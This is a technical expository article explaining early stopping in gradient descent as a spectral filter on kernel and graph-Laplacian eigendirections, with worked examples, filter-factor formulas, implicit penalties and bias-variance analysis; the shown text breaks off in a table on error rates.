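# Early stopping as a spectral filter: how training time selects among the eigendirections of a kernel or graph

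## Kernels, graphs, eigendirections and gradient descent

Early stopping means ending an iterative fitting procedure before it has matched its data as closely as it can. In machine learning the procedure is usually gradient descent, which starts from a simple model and corrects it in many small steps. Practitioners stop it early because a model that matches its training data too closely often predicts new data badly. For models that use a fixed measure of similarity between data points, the effect can be described exactly. The fit splits into independent components, each with its own speed, and the stopping time determines which of them the fitted function contains. Such a rule is called a spectral filter, after the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) of the matrix that determines the speeds.

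### Regression and overfitting

In regression, each of n training examples pairs an input xᵢ with a number yᵢ, its label. The usual assumption is

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + wᵢ,

where f* is the function of interest and wᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The aim is to recover f*, but only the labels are available, so the fitting procedure makes the squared differences between predictions and labels small. A flexible enough model can bring those differences to zero. That is interpolation, and an interpolating model has reproduced the noise along with the function. Overfitting is the stage at which the fit to the labels still improves while the distance from f* grows.

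Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013) demonstrated the effect with a small simulation in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*. They placed 100 evenly spaced points on the unit interval, took for f* a shallow V half a unit deep, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then they ran gradient descent and measured the squared distance from f* after every step, which they could do only because they had chosen f*. The error fell quickly, reached its lowest point by about the twentieth step, and then rose. This happened both with a model that produces piecewise straight curves and with one that produces very smooth curves.

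### Kernels and their eigendirections

Both of those models are kernel methods. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that gives a similarity score to any pair of inputs. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), for instance, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

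and training consists of finding the weights c. Ordinary linear regression is the special case in which the similarity of two inputs is their inner product.

For n training inputs, the kernel matrix K is an n × n matrix that holds the similarity of every pair. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. K must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to each training point, so it is a pattern over the data. Throughout, λ denotes an eigenvalue of K/n, since dividing by n keeps the eigenvalues on a stable scale as the sample grows.

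Four points in a row show what the eigenvalues measure. Each point has similarity 1 with itself, ½ with each immediate neighbour and 0 with the rest, except that the two end points have similarity 1½ with themselves because they lack a neighbour on one side. Multiplying a pattern by the similarity matrix replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 2, 2) because neighbouring values have the same sign and add up. The zigzag (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38) keeps its shape but shrinks to 0.29 of its size because neighbouring values have opposite signs and largely cancel. Dividing the factors 2 and 0.29 by n = 4 gives the eigenvalues λ, which are 0.5 for the constant pattern and 0.07 for the zigzag.

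A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so any set of n labels can be written as a weighted sum of them. The matrix only rescales each eigenvector, by its eigenvalue λ, so we call the eigenvectors eigendirections. Those with the largest λ are the leading eigendirections, and the others are trailing. With common kernels, the leading eigendirections are smooth because these kernels give nearby points high similarity, but the definition of a kernel does not require this.

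Small eigenvalues make exact fitting sensitive to small changes in the labels. To fit the labels exactly, the weights c must satisfy Kc = y. In the lecture slides *Spectral Regularization*, Rosasco (2008) solves this equation one eigenvector at a time, dividing the component of y along each eigenvector of K by the corresponding eigenvalue. In the four-point example, noise along the constant pattern is halved in the weights, while noise along the zigzag is multiplied by 3.4. With a Gaussian kernel on a hundred close points, the smallest eigenvalues are so small that a tiny change in the labels can change the weights greatly.

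### The graph Laplacian and its reversed order

The same four points also form a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges. Joining each point to the next gives a path graph with three edges. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, where the adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of joined vertices and the diagonal matrix D lists the degrees, the number of edges at each vertex. Applied to a function on the vertices, L subtracts the average over the neighbours from the value at each vertex and multiplies the result by the degree (Kelner and Nachin, 2009, lecture notes in *An Algorithmist's Toolkit*).

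A constant pattern has no such differences, so its Laplacian eigenvalue is 0. For any other eigenvector, the eigenvalue is the sum of squared differences across the edges divided by the sum of squared values, so it measures how rough the pattern is. For (1, −1, −1, 1), the differences across the three edges are 2, 0 and 2 in size. Their squares add to 8 and the squared values add to 4, so the eigenvalue is 2.

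The similarity matrix in the previous example is 2I − L/2, where I is the identity matrix. It has the same eigenvectors as L, and each eigenvalue μ of L corresponds to the eigenvalue 2 − μ/2 of the similarity matrix.

| Pattern on the four points | Laplacian eigenvalue μ | Kernel eigenvalue λ = (2 − μ/2)/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slope (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92) | 0.59 | 0.43 |
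| Valley (1, −1, −1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Zigzag (0.38, −0.92, 0.92, −0.38) | 3.41 | 0.07 |

Smooth patterns have large kernel eigenvalues but small Laplacian ones, so the leading eigendirections on a graph are those with the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues. This reversal holds for a whole family of graph kernels. Smola and Kondor (2003), in *Kernels and Regularization on Graphs*, build the family by applying positive, decreasing functions to the Laplacian's eigenvalues. Because the functions are decreasing, low roughness gives a high kernel eigenvalue. The family includes the diffusion kernel exp(−sL), where s > 0 sets how far similarity spreads along the edges. The Laplacian itself would also qualify as a kernel, since it is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, but its leading eigendirection would be the zigzag.

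Many applications use a normalised Laplacian instead, so that vertices with many edges do not dominate. Wildstrom's *Introducing Spectral Graph Theory* defines it as L multiplied on both sides by D to the power −½. Normalising changes the eigenvalues and, on an irregular graph, the eigenvectors too. The eigenvector at eigenvalue 0 becomes proportional to the square root of the degree.

### Gradient descent, gradient flow and training time

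Gradient descent on the squared error starts from some function, usually f₀ = 0, and repeatedly moves a small distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a kernel method each step is

fₖ₊₁(x) = fₖ(x) + (η/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ)) K(x, xᵢ),

where η is the step size and k counts the steps. The difference yᵢ − fₖ(xᵢ) is the residual, the part of a label that the model has not yet fitted. Every training point adds a copy of its own similarity function, scaled by its residual, so a correction at one point spreads to the points that resemble it.

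At the training points alone, with the fitted values and labels collected into vectors, the step becomes

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ + η (K/n)(y − fₖ).

Each step of gradient descent subtracts ηK/n times the residual from the residual. Along an eigendirection of K/n with eigenvalue λ, each step therefore multiplies the residual's component by 1 − ηλ, independently of the other components. In the four-point example with η = 1, the first step from zero fits 43 per cent of the slope in the labels and 7 per cent of the zigzag.

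The algebra becomes simpler when the steps are very small. Rearranging the update and letting η shrink gives a differential equation,

df/dt = (K/n)(y − f),

known as gradient flow. Its clock is the training time t = ηk. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, point out that gradient descent is the forward Euler method, the most basic numerical scheme for following such an equation. The gap between the two, up to any fixed time, is at most proportional to the step size, provided that the step is smaller than one over the largest eigenvalue. Training time is therefore a better measure of progress than the number of steps. The twenty steps of 0.25 in the V-shaped simulation amount to t = 5, and fifty steps of 0.1 would have led to nearly the same curve. If the step size varies, the running sum of the steps takes the place of ηk.

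Early stopping selects the function at some finite t. As t goes to infinity, the fitted values approach the labels, provided every λ is positive. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares the path gradient descent takes on a sample with the path it would take on the whole population of data. Both paths start at the same point. The population path moves toward f*, while the sample path usually ends at an overfitted function, and the gap between them can widen with every step. A good stopping time is therefore late enough for the population path to get near f* but early enough that the sample path is still close to it.

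### Letting components in and taking them out

The results so far don't imply that a shorter run always gives a smoother result. We can picture the four points as beads that slide on vertical wires. In one experiment, all the beads start at height zero and the labels pull them according to the kernel update above. The overall level and slope of the labels appear early and the zigzag appears last, so stopping early gives a smooth arrangement.

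In a second experiment, the beads start at the heights of the labels, but the labels don't pull on them afterwards. Each bead instead drifts towards the average height of its neighbours. The zigzag is present from the start and fades first, then the slope fades, and eventually all the beads are level. Stopping early therefore preserves the zigzag, which only a longer run removes.

The first experiment is an admitting filter, in which components start at or near zero and enter over time. The second is a removing filter, in which components are present at the start and decay. Both have the same eigendirections, so the eigendirections alone do not determine what stopping early does. Its effect also depends on the starting point, the loss, and whether each component grows towards a target or shrinks towards zero. Whether the surviving components are the useful ones depends on the noise and on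 the target's alignment, meaning how much of f* lies along the leading eigendirections.

### A short history of early stopping

The iteration came from applied mathematics. Landweber's 1951 University of Maryland dissertation, *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind*, applied it to the flow around elongated bodies. In an equation of this type, the unknown is a function and only a smoothed version of it is available. Such problems are often ill-posed: a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change sharply when the data change slightly. Landweber's method repeatedly adds a correction computed from the residual, and for squared error it is the same as gradient descent. Strand (1974), in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration*, studied how the iteration responds to each singular function (the counterpart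 of an eigenvector for such an operator) and showed how to shape that response by inserting an extra operator into the correction. Later writers on early stopping, including Raskutti and colleagues and Ali and colleagues, trace the idea to Strand's paper.

Neural network researchers saw the same effect in practice. In 1989 experiments reported in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard trained networks on 64 noisy points from 16 classes and tested them on a second noisy copy of the same points. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the data, the accuracy of a network with 128 hidden units rose from 47.2 to 91.1 per cent on the training set and fell from 40.5 to 28.1 per cent on the test set. For a speech recogniser, they stopped training when accuracy on separate data stopped improving. These networks had no fixed kernel, so the results show overfitting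 with longer training but don't confirm the spectral explanation.

Statisticians reached the iteration again through boosting, which builds a strong predictor out of many weak ones. In *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) analysed a version that fits a simple smoother to the data, then repeatedly fits it to the residuals. John Tukey had proposed a single round of this refitting in 1977 under the name "twicing". Bühlmann and Yu treated the number of rounds as the smoothing parameter and proved that, for a broad class of smoothers, the fit converges to interpolation of the data as the number of rounds grows.

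In *Spectral Algorithms for Supervised Learning*, Lo Gerfo, Rosasco and colleagues (2007) identified Landweber's iteration, gradient descent on a kernel model and this form of boosting as the same algorithm. They placed it in a family of methods that differ only in the function they apply to the kernel matrix's eigenvalues. When learning from a sample, unlike in the classical equations, the inputs are also random, so the kernel matrix and its eigendirections are estimates. Yao and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time still approaches f* as the sample grows, for a wide range of kernels. Their guaranteed rates were slower than the best possible, as they acknowledged, and their stopping time depends on how smooth the unknown function is.

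## How the stopping time becomes a filter

After ten steps of size 1 in the four-point example, the fit contains 99.6 per cent of the slope in the labels but only 53 per cent of the zigzag. Both numbers come from a formula that gives this fraction for any eigendirection and any stopping time.

### Solving one direction at a time

Recall the update for the fitted values, which start at f₀ = 0:

fₖ₊₁ = fₖ + η (K/n)(y − fₖ).

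Let u be an eigenvector of K/n with length 1 and eigenvalue λ. The inner product of u with a vector measures how much of the pattern u the vector contains. Write aₖ for the amount in the fitted values after k steps and b for the amount in the labels. Because K/n is symmetric, the inner product of u with (K/n)(y − fₖ) is λ times the inner product of u with y − fₖ. The update for n values therefore reduces to an update for one number,

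aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + ηλ(b − aₖ),

in which no other eigendirection appears. Subtracting both sides from b gives

b − aₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)(b − aₖ).

Each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηλ, so after k steps the gap is (1 − ηλ)ᵏ times its starting value. The starting value is b, because a₀ = 0. Hence

aₖ = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ] b.

The bracket is the filter factor of gradient descent. It depends on the eigenvalue, the step size and the number of steps, but not on the labels.

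For gradient flow the same projection turns the differential equation into da/dt = λ(b − a). The gap b − a now shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which means that it decays exponentially, and

a(t) = [1 − exp(−λt)] b.

The two formulas agree in the limit of small steps. If k steps cover a fixed training time t, then η = t/k, and (1 − λt/k)ᵏ approaches exp(−λt) as k grows. They are already close at ordinary step sizes. For λ = 0.1, 100 steps of size 0.1 give a filter factor of 0.634, and gradient flow at t = 10 gives 0.632.

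Recombining the directions gives f(t) = (I − exp(−tK/n)) y. The exponential of a matrix has the same eigenvectors as the matrix, and its eigenvalues are the exponentials of the matrix's eigenvalues. The derivation uses only the symmetry of the operator and the sign of its eigenvalues, so the formulas also appear well outside ordinary regression. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) uses both formulas for models that learn from weak supervisors. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) derives the gradient-flow version for a kernel description of diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise.

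Solving Kc = y exactly is unstable because it divides each component of the labels by nλ. The filter also removes this instability. Gradient flow multiplies each component by (1 − exp(−λt))/(nλ) instead. Since 1 − exp(−λt) never exceeds λt, this multiplier never exceeds t/n. In the four-point example, ten steps of gradient descent multiply noise along the zigzag by 1.8 in the weights, while the exact solution multiplies it by 3.4. Lo Gerfo and colleagues include a cap of this kind in their definition of an admissible filter. They also require the filter factor to approach 1 as t grows, so that a long enough run recovers every component.

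### A soft boundary near 1/t

The factor in the gradient-flow formula depends on the eigenvalue λ and the training time t only through their product. When λt is much smaller than 1, the factor is close to λt, and the fit contains almost nothing of that direction. When λt is much larger than 1, the factor is close to 1. The transition occurs around λ = 1/t, where the factor is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632.

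Raskutti and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent, each filter factor lies between half of min{1, λt} and min{1, λt}, where t is the running sum of the step sizes. The step sizes may shrink over time, but none may exceed 1 or the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. To within a factor of two, the filter therefore rises linearly with λ until λ = 1/t and is flat beyond that.

The boundary is wide: the factor reaches 10 per cent at λt = 0.105 and 90 per cent at λt = 2.30, so eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 22 can both be in transition. Training longer doesn't sharpen the boundary, because on a logarithmic scale of eigenvalues, increasing t shifts the curve towards smaller values without changing its shape. If one eigenvalue is twice another, their factors differ by at most 0.25 at any stopping time, reaching that maximum when they are 0.75 and 0.50.

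Spectral cut-off, which Lo Gerfo and colleagues include in the same family of methods, is a sharp filter that completely fits every direction with an eigenvalue above a threshold and leaves out every direction below it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* distinguishes it from gradient flow by noting that a cut-off is a projection, so applying it to its own output changes nothing. If gradient flow instead runs from zero for a finite positive time, then runs again from zero for the same time with the fitted values as labels, the second run squares every filter factor and shrinks the partly fitted directions further.

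Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero have a filter factor of zero at every t. If the labels have a component along such a direction, training never fits it, and the model can't interpolate the labels.

### Three eigenvalues at four stopping times

Suppose a kernel matrix has only three non-zero eigenvalues, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The gradient-flow factors are as follows.

| Eigenvalue λ | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
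|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| Sum | 0.737 | 1.727 | 2.632 | 3.000 |

At t = 10, the fit contains essentially all of the leading component, about two thirds of the middle one and a tenth of the trailing one. At t = 100, it contains all of the middle component and 0.632 of the trailing one. Because the training times and the eigenvalues are both spaced by factors of ten, each column repeats the previous column one row lower.

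The component along a direction with eigenvalue λ reaches 99 per cent of its final value at t = 4.6/λ, which is 4.6, 46 and 460 for eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Most of a run to convergence therefore goes to fitting the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, while the components along the other two hardly change.

### Effective degrees of freedom

The bottom row of the table gives the effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the filter factors. Ordinary least squares with three independent features fits three directions completely and does not fit the rest, so its sum is exactly 3. Early stopping gives fractional values, such as 1.727 at t = 10 and 2.632 at t = 100.

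The sum, called the effective degrees of freedom, measures how strongly the fitted values respond to their own labels. If we raise one label slightly and refit with the same stopping time, the fitted value at that point moves by some fraction of the change, and the sum is the total of these fractions over all n points. It is 0 for a fit that ignores the labels and n for a fit that interpolates them.

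Each filter factor is at most λt, so their sum, the effective degrees of freedom, is at most t times the sum of the eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of K/n add up to the average similarity of a training point with itself, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, the effective degrees of freedom can't exceed t, however many training points there are. In the simulation with the shallow V, the error reached its minimum by about t = 5, so the Gaussian-kernel fit used at most about 5 degrees of freedom on 100 points.

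Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, calculated the effective degrees of freedom for larger problems. They trained wide neural networks and took the eigenvalues from the neural tangent kernel, a fixed kernel that approximates how such networks learn. In three simulations with 1,000 training examples, a statistical stopping rule ended training at 9.5, 26.1 and 28.3 effective degrees of freedom. When they predicted four clinical traits from blood proteins, with about 27,000 people in the training set, the values ranged from 78 for systolic blood pressure to 191 for LDL cholesterol.

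Those results show why step counts are a poor measure of complexity across problems. The cholesterol model stopped after 138 iterations and the body mass index model after 140, but the second had only 169 effective degrees of freedom. The two models used different proteins as inputs, so their kernel matrices had different eigenvalues, and the models fit different amounts of the labels in nearly the same number of iterations.

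### The penalty that each stopping time implies

Ali and colleagues prove that early stopping gives the exact solution of a penalised problem, with a different penalty for each stopping time, even though it adds no penalty to the squared error.

They work with linear regression, where the prediction is Xβ for a matrix X of features and a vector β of coefficients. The matrix XᵀX/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K/n, but its eigenvectors are directions in feature space. If the features have mean zero, each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. The theorem is that the gradient-flow coefficients at time t are the unique minimiser of

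(1/n)‖y − Xβ‖² + βᵀQₜβ,

where Qₜ has the same eigenvectors as XᵀX/n and multiplies the squared coefficient along each one by

q = λ/(exp(λt) − 1).

Along a single direction, minimising the squared error plus q times the squared coefficient fits a fraction λ/(λ + q) of the labels' component. Setting that fraction equal to 1 − exp(−λt) and solving gives the expression for q above. For gradient descent, (1 − ηλ)⁻ᵏ replaces exp(λt), and the result is again exact at every step, as long as η is smaller than the inverse of the largest eigenvalue.

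At t = 10, the penalties for the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are 0.00005, 0.058 and 0.095. Penalties are larger for low-variance directions but never exceed 1/t. They shrink as training continues, and by t = 100 the penalty for the eigenvalue 0.01 has fallen to 0.006. Ridge regression, by contrast, applies the same penalty to every direction.

The coefficient penalty understates how strongly early stopping penalizes trailing directions, because a direction with little variance needs a large coefficient to change the predictions much. Yao, Wang and colleagues state the problem in terms of the fitted values, so it also applies to any fixed kernel. The squared component of the fitted values along each eigenvector then has penalty weight 1/(exp(λt) − 1), relative to a squared error that is not divided by n. For the same three eigenvalues at t = 10, the weights are 0.00005, 0.58 and 9.5.

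A quadratic penalty corresponds to a prior belief. Ali and colleagues show that, with normally distributed noise, the gradient-flow estimate is the Bayes estimate under a prior on the coefficients with mean zero and covariance proportional to the inverse of Qₜ. This prior gives the fitted values a variance of σ²(exp(λt) − 1) along an eigendirection with eigenvalue λ. At t = 10, the variance is about 22,000σ² for the eigenvalue 1, 1.7σ² for 0.1 and 0.1σ² for 0.01. Stopping at t = 10 therefore amounts to assuming that f* lies overwhelmingly along the leading direction. This assumption depends only on the inputs and the stopping time, and the labels may or may not support it.

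### Predictions at new inputs

So far the eigenvectors have assigned values only to training points. To extend an eigenvector u to a new input x, take the weighted sum

u(x) = (1/(nλ)) · Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)uᵢ.

The Nyström extension returns the original value at a training point, because multiplying u by K rescales it by nλ. At any other point, it computes a value from that point's similarities to the training points. Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito (2010) show in *On Learning with Integral Operators* that the extended functions stay orthogonal in the space of functions that the kernel generates.

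For instance, suppose we add a point halfway between the second and third of the four points, with similarity ¾ to each of those two and ¼ to each endpoint. The constant pattern extends to (¼ + ¾ + ¾ + ¼)/2 = 1 at the new point. The valley (1, −1, −1, 1) extends to −1, its value at the two middle points. The slope and the zigzag extend to 0 because their values on the two sides cancel.

The prediction at x is then the sum over eigendirections of

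[1 − exp(−λt)] · b · u(x),

with the same filter factors and label components b as before. Stopping time therefore has the same effect on a new input as on a training point: it determines how much of each extended pattern enters the prediction. The division by nλ could make a trailing pattern very large between training points, but the filter factor shrinks in proportion to λ and holds the product in check.

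### Sample eigenvectors and population eigenfunctions

A different sample of inputs would give a different kernel matrix, with different eigenvectors. To say what the filter does to f* itself, theorists compare the matrix with an operator that doesn't depend on the sample. Multiplying a pattern by K/n averages similarity times value over the n training points. The population operator takes the same average over the whole distribution of inputs,

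(Lf)(x) = ∫ K(x, s) f(s) dρ(s),

where ρ is that distribution. Its eigenvectors are functions, so we call them eigenfunctions. If one could train on the entire population, gradient flow would multiply the component of f* along each eigenfunction by 1 − exp(−λt), with λ now an eigenvalue of L. Lo Gerfo and colleagues treat learning from a sample as a disturbed version of this ideal problem, in which noisy labels replace f* and K/n replaces L.

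The disturbance shrinks as the sample grows. Rosasco and colleagues bound the difference between matching eigenvalues of K/n and L by a constant divided by √n. If no input has a self-similarity above 1, their bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 5.4/√n, or 0.054 for 10,000 examples. That is accurate enough for an eigenvalue of 1 but too loose to be useful for one of 0.01. The bound covers the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. But an error of δ in an eigenvalue can change the filter factor by as much as δt, so the comparison becomes less reliable as training continues.

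Eigenvectors are harder to estimate when their eigenvalues are close. Rosasco and colleagues compare the space spanned by the leading eigenfunctions with its estimate from the sample, and their error bound grows with the inverse square of the gap between the last eigenvalue included and the next. Under the same conditions as before, the guarantee begins at roughly 47,000 examples for a gap of 0.1 and 4.7 million for a gap of 0.01. This matters less for early stopping because nearly equal eigenvalues have nearly equal filter factors, so mixing up the two directions barely changes the fit. A sharp cut-off between the two eigenvalues would be far more sensitive to the mistake.

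The small eigenvalues of a sample can behave quite differently from those of the population. Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, studies linear regression with infinitely many features, a setting that includes many kernel methods. In one of Cheng's examples, the population eigenvalues fall only just fast enough to have a finite sum. As n grows, most of the n sample eigenvalues cluster around a single value, even though the population eigenvalues keep falling. The many tiny directions add little to the similarity between different points, but together they raise every point's similarity with itself, which lifts all the small sample eigenvalues by about the same amount. Gradient flow then fits the corresponding directions at nearly the same speed, so no stopping time can select among them.

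The filter is exact on the sample eigendirections at every stopping time, but it can't always be applied directly to population eigenvalues. Cheng notes that earlier risk formulas apply it this way, and that they cover stopping times at which 1/t is still far above the bulk of the small sample eigenvalues. When 1/t falls to the level of that bulk, the formulas need corrections for the distorted spectrum, which Cheng derives for gradient flow and a wide class of other filters.

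### Conditions behind the formula

The derivation assumes nothing about the labels, which could be pure noise. It does rely on four conditions about training.

- The loss is the squared error. Its gradient is proportional to the residual, and this is what lets each eigendirection evolve by itself. With most other losses, the correction at a point is a curved function of the current prediction, so the components influence one another.
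- The kernel stays fixed, so that the same eigenvectors serve at every step. Yao, Wang and colleagues identify one exception. If the kernel matrix changes but its versions at different times all share their eigenvectors, the formula survives with each eigenvalue replaced by its average over time.
- Training starts from zero. From any other starting function, the filter factor applies to the difference between the labels and the initial fitted values, and a remnant of the start persists in the fit, as a later section describes.
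- The steps are small. The descent formula is correct algebra for any step size, but its factor rises steadily from 0 to 1 only if ηλ is at most 1 in every direction. Lo Gerfo and colleagues use η = 1, which is safe because they assume self-similarities of at most 1, and no eigenvalue of K/n can then exceed 1. The gradient-flow formula also needs steps short enough for gradient descent to follow the continuous path closely.

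## Why holding back small eigenvalues can improve prediction

Leaving components with small eigenvalues out of the fit improves or worsens prediction depending on whether they are mostly noise or mostly signal. To compare the noise with the signal, we can split the expected error into one part per eigendirection and track each part during training.

### Signal and noise along one direction

Suppose the true function is linear, with coefficient θ along an eigenvector of XᵀX/n with eigenvalue λ. The labels' component along the matching left singular vector of X is then √(nλ)·θ plus noise with variance σ². Dividing this component by √(nλ) gives an estimate of θ with variance σ²/(nλ). The variance is large when λ is small because the inputs barely vary in that direction, so the slope is hard to measure.

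Gradient flow multiplies the estimate by the filter factor 1 − exp(−λt). Its error therefore has two parts: the signal still missing, θ exp(−λt), and the noise already admitted. The noise has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes when we square the error and average over the noise. What remains is

θ² exp(−2λt) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−λt))²/λ.

The first term is the squared bias, which falls from θ² to zero. The second is the variance, which rises from zero to σ²/(nλ). Ali and colleagues sum this expression over all directions to get the estimation risk, the expected squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients.

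With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the variance eventually reaches 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 1, 0.1 for an eigenvalue of 0.1, and 1 for an eigenvalue of 0.01. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive the same kind of sum and note that the directions with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues harm generalization most and are also the slowest to learn. Early stopping therefore works because training can end after the model has learned the well-measured directions but before it has fit the worst of the noise.

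### The best time for a single direction

Write g for the filter factor. The error along one direction is θ²(1 − g)² + g²σ²/(nλ), and setting its derivative to zero gives

g = nλθ²/(nλθ² + σ²).

The denominator is the expected squared size of the labels' component, and the numerator is the signal's contribution to it. The best filter factor is therefore the signal's share of that expected squared size. If signal and noise contribute equally, the fit should contain half of the component.

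Solving 1 − exp(−λt) = g for the time gives

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + nλθ²/σ²).

The ratio nλθ²/σ² is the direction's signal-to-noise ratio. When this ratio is large, the best stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, and Advani and Saxe argue for the same slow growth in their model as a whole. When the ratio is far below 1, the best stopping time is close to nθ²/σ² and hardly depends on the eigenvalue. If the direction has no signal, the best stopping time is zero.

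When the labels are noisy, each direction has a finite best stopping time. Training past the latest of these times increases the expected error along every direction that is still changing. Some finite stopping time therefore has a lower expected estimation risk than training to convergence, although the difference may be tiny.

### One stopping time for all directions

A single run has one stopping time for all eigendirections. With the same eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, 100 examples, σ² = 1, and true coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.1, the sum of the three errors is lowest at about t = 18.

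| Eigenvalue λ | Coefficient θ | Best time for this direction | Error at that time | Error at t = 18 | Error at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 24.0 | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 1.000 |
| Sum | | | 0.111 | 0.141 | 1.110 |

At t = 18 the fit contains 83 per cent of the middle component and 16 per cent of the trailing one, when the best amounts would be 91 and 1 per cent. The shared stopping time is therefore too early for the middle component and too late for the trailing one, but it still cuts the total error to about an eighth of its value at convergence. Nearly all of that reduction comes from keeping out noise along the trailing direction.

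The best single stopping time for all eigendirections has no simple general formula. Ali and colleagues found it difficult to derive even when all the coefficients have the same expected size. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) computes the best time for each eigendirection, then substitutes one representative eigenvalue to get a single estimate. This estimate is approximate because the exact optimum depends on how the true coefficients line up with the eigenvectors.

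The total error can have more than one minimum during training. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) describes it as a sum of U-shaped curves, one for each feature. If the features have very different scales, the sum can fall, rise and fall again, so stopping at the first rise may miss a lower minimum later in the run.

### From coefficients to predictions

Estimation risk weights an error in any coefficient equally, but predictions depend little on a coefficient if the inputs hardly vary in its direction. For predictions at the training inputs, each direction's error is multiplied by λ:

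λθ² exp(−2λt) + (σ²/n)(1 − exp(−λt))².

Each fully fitted direction now adds the same variance, σ²/n. The best time for each direction doesn't change, but the trailing directions have less influence on the best common time. In the example, that time moves from 18 to about 23. Stopping at 23 lowers the prediction error from 0.030 to 0.020, a much smaller gain than the eightfold gain for the coefficients. The gain can be larger with a kernel that has as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are examples, because interpolation then adds n terms of σ²/n, or σ² in total.

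The error at new inputs depends on how much those inputs vary along each eigenvector of the sample. In Advani and Saxe's model, the population of inputs varies equally in every direction. A small sample eigenvalue therefore arises by chance because the sample is limited, and new inputs vary as much along its eigenvector as along any other. As a result, the test error includes the variance σ²/(nλ) without a factor of λ to reduce it.

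These accidental small eigenvalues are most harmful when the number of examples equals the number of coefficients, because some of them then lie arbitrarily close to zero. With 100 coefficients, Advani and Saxe's test error spikes at 100 examples, and the spike grows with training time. With twice or half as many examples, a gap separates the smallest non-zero eigenvalue from zero, which limits the harm.

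The guarantee that stopping at some finite time beats training to convergence doesn't cover every measure of error on new inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, describe kernels whose classification error on new inputs keeps falling until the model fits the training labels exactly.

### Eigenvalue decay and alignment

General results about early stopping usually rest on two assumptions, one about the kernel and the inputs and the other about f*.

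The capacity condition specifies how fast the eigenvalues decay. Typically the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. At time t the fit contains most of each component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1/t, or roughly the first t^(1/α) directions. The partly fitted directions beyond them change the variance only by a constant factor, so the variance of the predictions is of order σ²t^(1/α)/n. With α = 2, training must run four times as long to fit twice as many directions.

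The source condition describes how strongly f* concentrates in the leading directions. It requires the component of f* along the i-th eigenfunction to equal λᵢ^r gᵢ, where the squares of the gᵢ have a finite sum. A larger r forces the trailing components to be smaller. Yao and colleagues compare the condition to a low-pass filter on f*. At r = ½, the condition means that f* belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates.

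This condition also limits the bias. The squared bias at time t is the sum of λᵢ^(2r) gᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt). For a fixed t, the factor λ^(2r) exp(−2λt) is largest at λ = r/t, where it equals (r/(et))^(2r). The squared bias therefore falls at least as fast as t^(−s), where s = 2r. Components with eigenvalues near the filter's boundary at 1/t can contribute most to the bias, because training has already fitted those with larger eigenvalues and the condition keeps those with smaller eigenvalues small.

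### How the error shrinks with more data

Leaving out constants, the prediction error at time t is

t^(−s) + t^(1/α)/n.

The first term falls with time and the second rises, so the best order of magnitude for t makes them equal. This happens when t^(s + 1/α) = n, or

t = n^(α/(sα + 1)).

Substituting this time into either term gives an error of order n^(−sα/(sα + 1)). By then, the filter has admitted about t^(1/α) = n^(1/(sα + 1)) directions.

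The formulas give the following values for α = 2. Because the formulas leave out constants, the values show how the cases compare but do not predict the error in any particular problem.

| Alignment s | Best t for n = 1,000 | Directions admitted | Error for n = 1,000 | Error for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
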